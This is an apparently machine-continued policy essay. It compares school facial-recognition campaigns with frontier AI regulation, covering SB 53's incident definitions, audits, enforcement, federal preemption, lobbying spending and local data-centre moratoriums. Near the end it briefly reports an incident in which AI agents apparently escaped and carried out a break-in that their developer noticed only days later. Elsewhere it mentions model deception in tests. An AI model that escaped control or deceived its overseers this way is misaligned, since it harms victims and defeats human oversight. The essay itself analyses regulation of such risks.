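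Disputes over which events a rule covers are more likely than disputes over which companies it covers. SB 53 does not treat a model's deception as a critical safety incident if it happened in a test designed to elicit it, and the developer designs the test. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework, the company replied that its own report had clarified what the framework meant. A camera maker has the same freedom to interpret a rule if it decides whether its search tool counts as facial recognition.

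A 269-page draft bill from members of the House would require twice-yearly outside audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Of all the lessons from the schools, the need for independent checks requires the least adjustment for AI developers. Lockport's audit shows how such a check can fail. SN Technologies paid for it, and the auditors never tested the cameras in the schools. An auditor who read only an AI developer's own documents would do no better. Developers can fairly object that inspectors with deeper access might leak trade secrets or the model itself. That risk justifies strict rules on auditors, but it does not justify letting a company classify its own accidents.

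### One enforcer or several

The attorneys general who enforce the frontier laws have not approved the conduct they investigate, unlike New York's education department, which approves the camera plans it polices. California's suit against OpenAI suggests that one determined official can do a lot. But an attorney general has a limited budget, and a successor may have other priorities. EPIC filed its complaint against five proctoring companies with a single attorney general, who brought no public case.

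A private right of action would let people go to court themselves. Verkada's decision to switch off face detection in Illinois suggests that vendors take such a right seriously.

The case against a private right of action is stronger for frontier AI laws than for laws on school cameras. A student can show that a camera scanned her face, but almost nobody could show that a missing risk assessment had injured them. If the law awarded money anyway, lawyers could bring large suits over paperwork. Illinois limited damages under its biometric law for a similar reason. Private suits could also undermine the best clause in SB 53, which makes developers follow the frameworks they publish. Every added promise would be a reason to sue, so a careful lawyer would advise the company to promise less.

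A narrower right to sue would avoid most of these problems. Anyone harmed by an incident could ask a court to make the developer follow its own framework, and could recover legal fees if they won. Hugging Face, for example, would have qualified in July. The fees matter, as Colorado's school law offers an injunction without them and no prominent suit has followed. This right would still help mainly after something had gone wrong. A second public enforcer would probably do more than private suits to enforce duties that apply earlier, such as publishing risk assessments.

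### What a higher government can give or take away

Lockport's campaigners got from the state what their school board had refused. In frontier AI, the states have already acted, and the main threat to their laws comes from Congress. The House draft that includes the audits would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Tech Times reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release on June 4. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

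The exchange the draft offers is not obviously bad. Supporters of a single national rule can point out that regular audits would check more than SB 53 does and would apply wherever a developer is based. The clause the House passed in 2025 offered nothing in return. The draft would in effect place a three-year moratorium on state legislatures, and like Colorado's moratorium on school contracts, it would lapse unless lawmakers renewed it. Developers would then have a reason to negotiate a lasting federal standard before it expired.

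Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterm elections but thinks the results could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Campaigners who win a state law on frontier AI should therefore plan for a second campaign in Washington. The school campaigners never needed one because Congress showed no interest in overriding New York's camera rules.

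### Harm that people can picture

Florida's ban on biometric scans in schools passed easily after a county scanned children's eyes without asking their parents, a grievance a legislator could explain in one sentence. By contrast, California's SB 53 mainly addresses catastrophes that cause dozens of casualties or enormous property damage, and no known incident of that size involves an AI model. The people such a catastrophe would hurt do not know who they are, so they do not turn up at hearings.

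The school campaigns did not always depend on past harm, however. New York's Assembly first passed its bill in June 2019, six months before Lockport switched its cameras on. It was enough that parents could picture their own child in a particular corridor. Frontier AI also has identifiable victims now, including the children in the state lawsuits over ChatGPT.

But anger about visible harm usually produces rules about that harm. The states that sued over ChatGPT relied mainly on consumer law, and school boards voted on chatbots in classrooms. Neither the lawsuits nor the votes deal with severe risks, such as an AI agent escaping from a test. Legislators could add duties on severe risks to a popular bill about children, but few voters would pay attention to those duties. The schools' experience is therefore a poor guide to winning rules against severe risks, though it gives a reasonable idea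 of how public attention will drift away from them.

### The money on the other side

SN Technologies sold Lockport a five-year software licence for $1.4 million. Anthropic now spends more than that on federal lobbying in a single quarter. It spent $1.97 million from April to June 2026, while OpenAI spent $1.2 million (Quartz, 2026, citing CNBC). From January to March, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI spent $1 million (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). Anthropic's total for the half-year, about $3.6 million, was more than it spent in all of 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026).

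The older technology companies have larger lobbying operations. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter, 88 of them for Alphabet alone. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. In New York and Colorado, Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association made most of the camera makers' public case. Some of the association's members, such as Avigilon, have large parent companies, but schools in one state were probably a small part of their business, so they had less reason to fight hard.

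The federal figures understate the developers' lobbying because they leave out Sacramento and Albany, where legislators wrote SB 53 and the RAISE Act. They may also overstate the opposition to regulation. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on AI safety standards among other things, and OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. Camera makers all wanted to sell to schools, but an AI developer may welcome a rule that also restrains its rivals. Still, a company can weaken the details of a law in private while supporting it in public, and few campaign groups have the staff to follow every draft.

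An industry's customers may influence legislation more than its lobbyists do. In Colorado, school officials who wanted the cameras got the exceptions into the law. AI developers have business customers in most industries who could ask for similar exceptions, and legislators will often find a local employer more sympathetic than a lobbyist. The school campaigners beat a small industry whose customers were mostly indifferent, so their success is little evidence of how campaigns would fare against a large industry whose customers care about the outcome.

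### Data centres, which towns can refuse

Developers need very large data centres to train and run their models, and a local government usually has to approve the site. Local restrictions were rare until 2026. Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, cite a survey by Michael Bommarito in which local moratoriums rose from 8 in June 2025 to 173 in June 2026. They put the total at more than 300 by late October. The count in ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) includes outright bans. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites more than 530 local laws by August, including some that only restrict data centres.

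Voters have been even more willing than councils. By November 4 they had decided 47 local measures on data centres in 2026, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control, according to Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. The measures vary a good deal in strength:

- Monterey Park, a Californian city of 60,000, voted on a permanent ban in June. Early results pointed to an easy win, Baustin (2026), in *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*, reported.
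- In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66 percent of voters backed a requirement that voters approve tax-financing districts above $10 million, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). That limits public subsidy and not construction itself.

Voters rejected the data centers for mostly local reasons. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organizers had fought these battles for years.

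The timing of the votes resembles the pattern in schools, where boards that had not bought surveillance technology found it easiest to say no. Boise, Idaho, approved a moratorium on "mega data centers" on November 10 with no applications pending. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes other governments that acted before any developer had proposed a project. In Memphis, where Elon Musk's company xAI already has a large facility, an 18-month pause failed on a 6–6 tie, and a 135-day pause passed 7–5. Some local governments doubted that they could impose a pause. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, twice declined to do so after lawyers questioned their authority, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's newsletter, *The Rack Report* (2026).

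Local moratoriums have had little effect on data center construction so far. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry, checked the projects one by one and estimated in October that the moratoriums would probably delay three of them, which account for 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in the affected areas (Tom's Hardware, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). For the rest, the moratorium did not cover the site or the permit, or did not overlap with the project's timeline. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) explains that most exposed projects either already had legal protection or would not need the blocked approval until after the pause ended. Colorado's 2022 moratorium on school contracts had the same two weaknesses, since it exempted existing deals and had an expiry date.

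Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* gives a much larger figure of at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in three months. Data Center Watch counts projects that any kind of opposition disrupted, while SemiAnalysis counts capacity that formal moratoriums will probably hold up. Developers can also replace a blocked site with another, so stopping a project in one town may not reduce the total capacity built. Both organisations sell their research, and Data Center Watch focuses on political risk, which gives it some reason to count generously.

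States have more power over construction than towns do. On September 21, Texas's environmental agency stopped issuing permits for data centres, adding to an audit of grid connections that the state had begun in August. Barkin and colleagues expect Texas to supply close to 30 percent of the capacity the country adds in 2028, and they call a long freeze there the biggest risk to their forecast. In July, New York's governor paused state environmental permits for the largest projects for up to a year, which Davis and Olson say has delayed nearly one gigawatt.

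Maine's legislature approved an 18-month pause on data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it after lawmakers refused to exempt a project in the town of Jay, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). The sponsors of New York's school moratorium also refused to exempt Lockport, but their governor still signed the bill. Refusing exemptions keeps a rule uniform, but campaigners should know how much the governor cares about the project.

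These restrictions govern where, when and on what terms a company builds. Candidates for governor have asked that developers pay for grid upgrades and publish studies of their water use, and Barkin and colleagues report that Amazon and Google have started to drop the non-disclosure agreements that kept projects secret. None of this requires a developer to test a model or report an escaped agent. A planning board would probably exceed its powers over land use if it made a permit depend on how the tenant trains its models.

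The restrictions have also come late, since roughly three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 leading states was already under construction by November. The Sanders bill is the only one of these proposals that would use construction as leverage for rules on AI itself, and it has little chance of passing soon. Brookings argues that pauses help only if officials use the time to gather data and agree on lasting oversight.

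### Is the comparison too weak to guide policy?

A sceptic could accept most of the lessons above and still doubt that school campaigns belong in a discussion of frontier AI. A district buys a finished product with a known purpose and loses little by sending it back. A developer makes something whose abilities it does not fully understand, competes with companies in other countries and can move its work elsewhere. The school cases are also few, and researchers know only about those that somebody wrote up. On this view, policymakers should instead study aviation or medicines, where governments inspect dangerous products before and after release. The school campaigns might even mislead policymakers by making a ban look like the natural goal.

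The Lockport case doesn't help officials decide how to test a model or how much risk to accept. Schools most often exert control by declining to buy a product, which has little effect on a developer's internal work.

The narrower case for the comparison is that deadlines, definitions and enforcement powers work in much the same way whatever the technology. In both fields, legislators had earlier chosen wording that left out a serious event. SB 53 did not cover the July break-in because its definition required a death or an injury, and New York's education department let Lockport's cameras go ahead because its rule covered only student data. The data centre fights involved companies far larger than any school camera maker and had a similar result. Short local pauses with exemptions achieved little, and broad state freezes worried the industry.

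Aviation and medicines are better models for inspection, but governments built the present systems in both industries after well-known disasters. The school campaigns are more useful for learning how people get a rule before a disaster and then keep it.

The disagreement is about why frontier rules are likely to fail. The school cases are a good guide if the causes are loose definitions, expiry dates and enforcers who don't act, but they offer almost nothing if the cause is that nobody can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. The July break-in involved both kinds of failure. California could fix its loose definition with an amendment. But OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from the victim, and no reporting deadline can start before the company notices that its agents have escaped.
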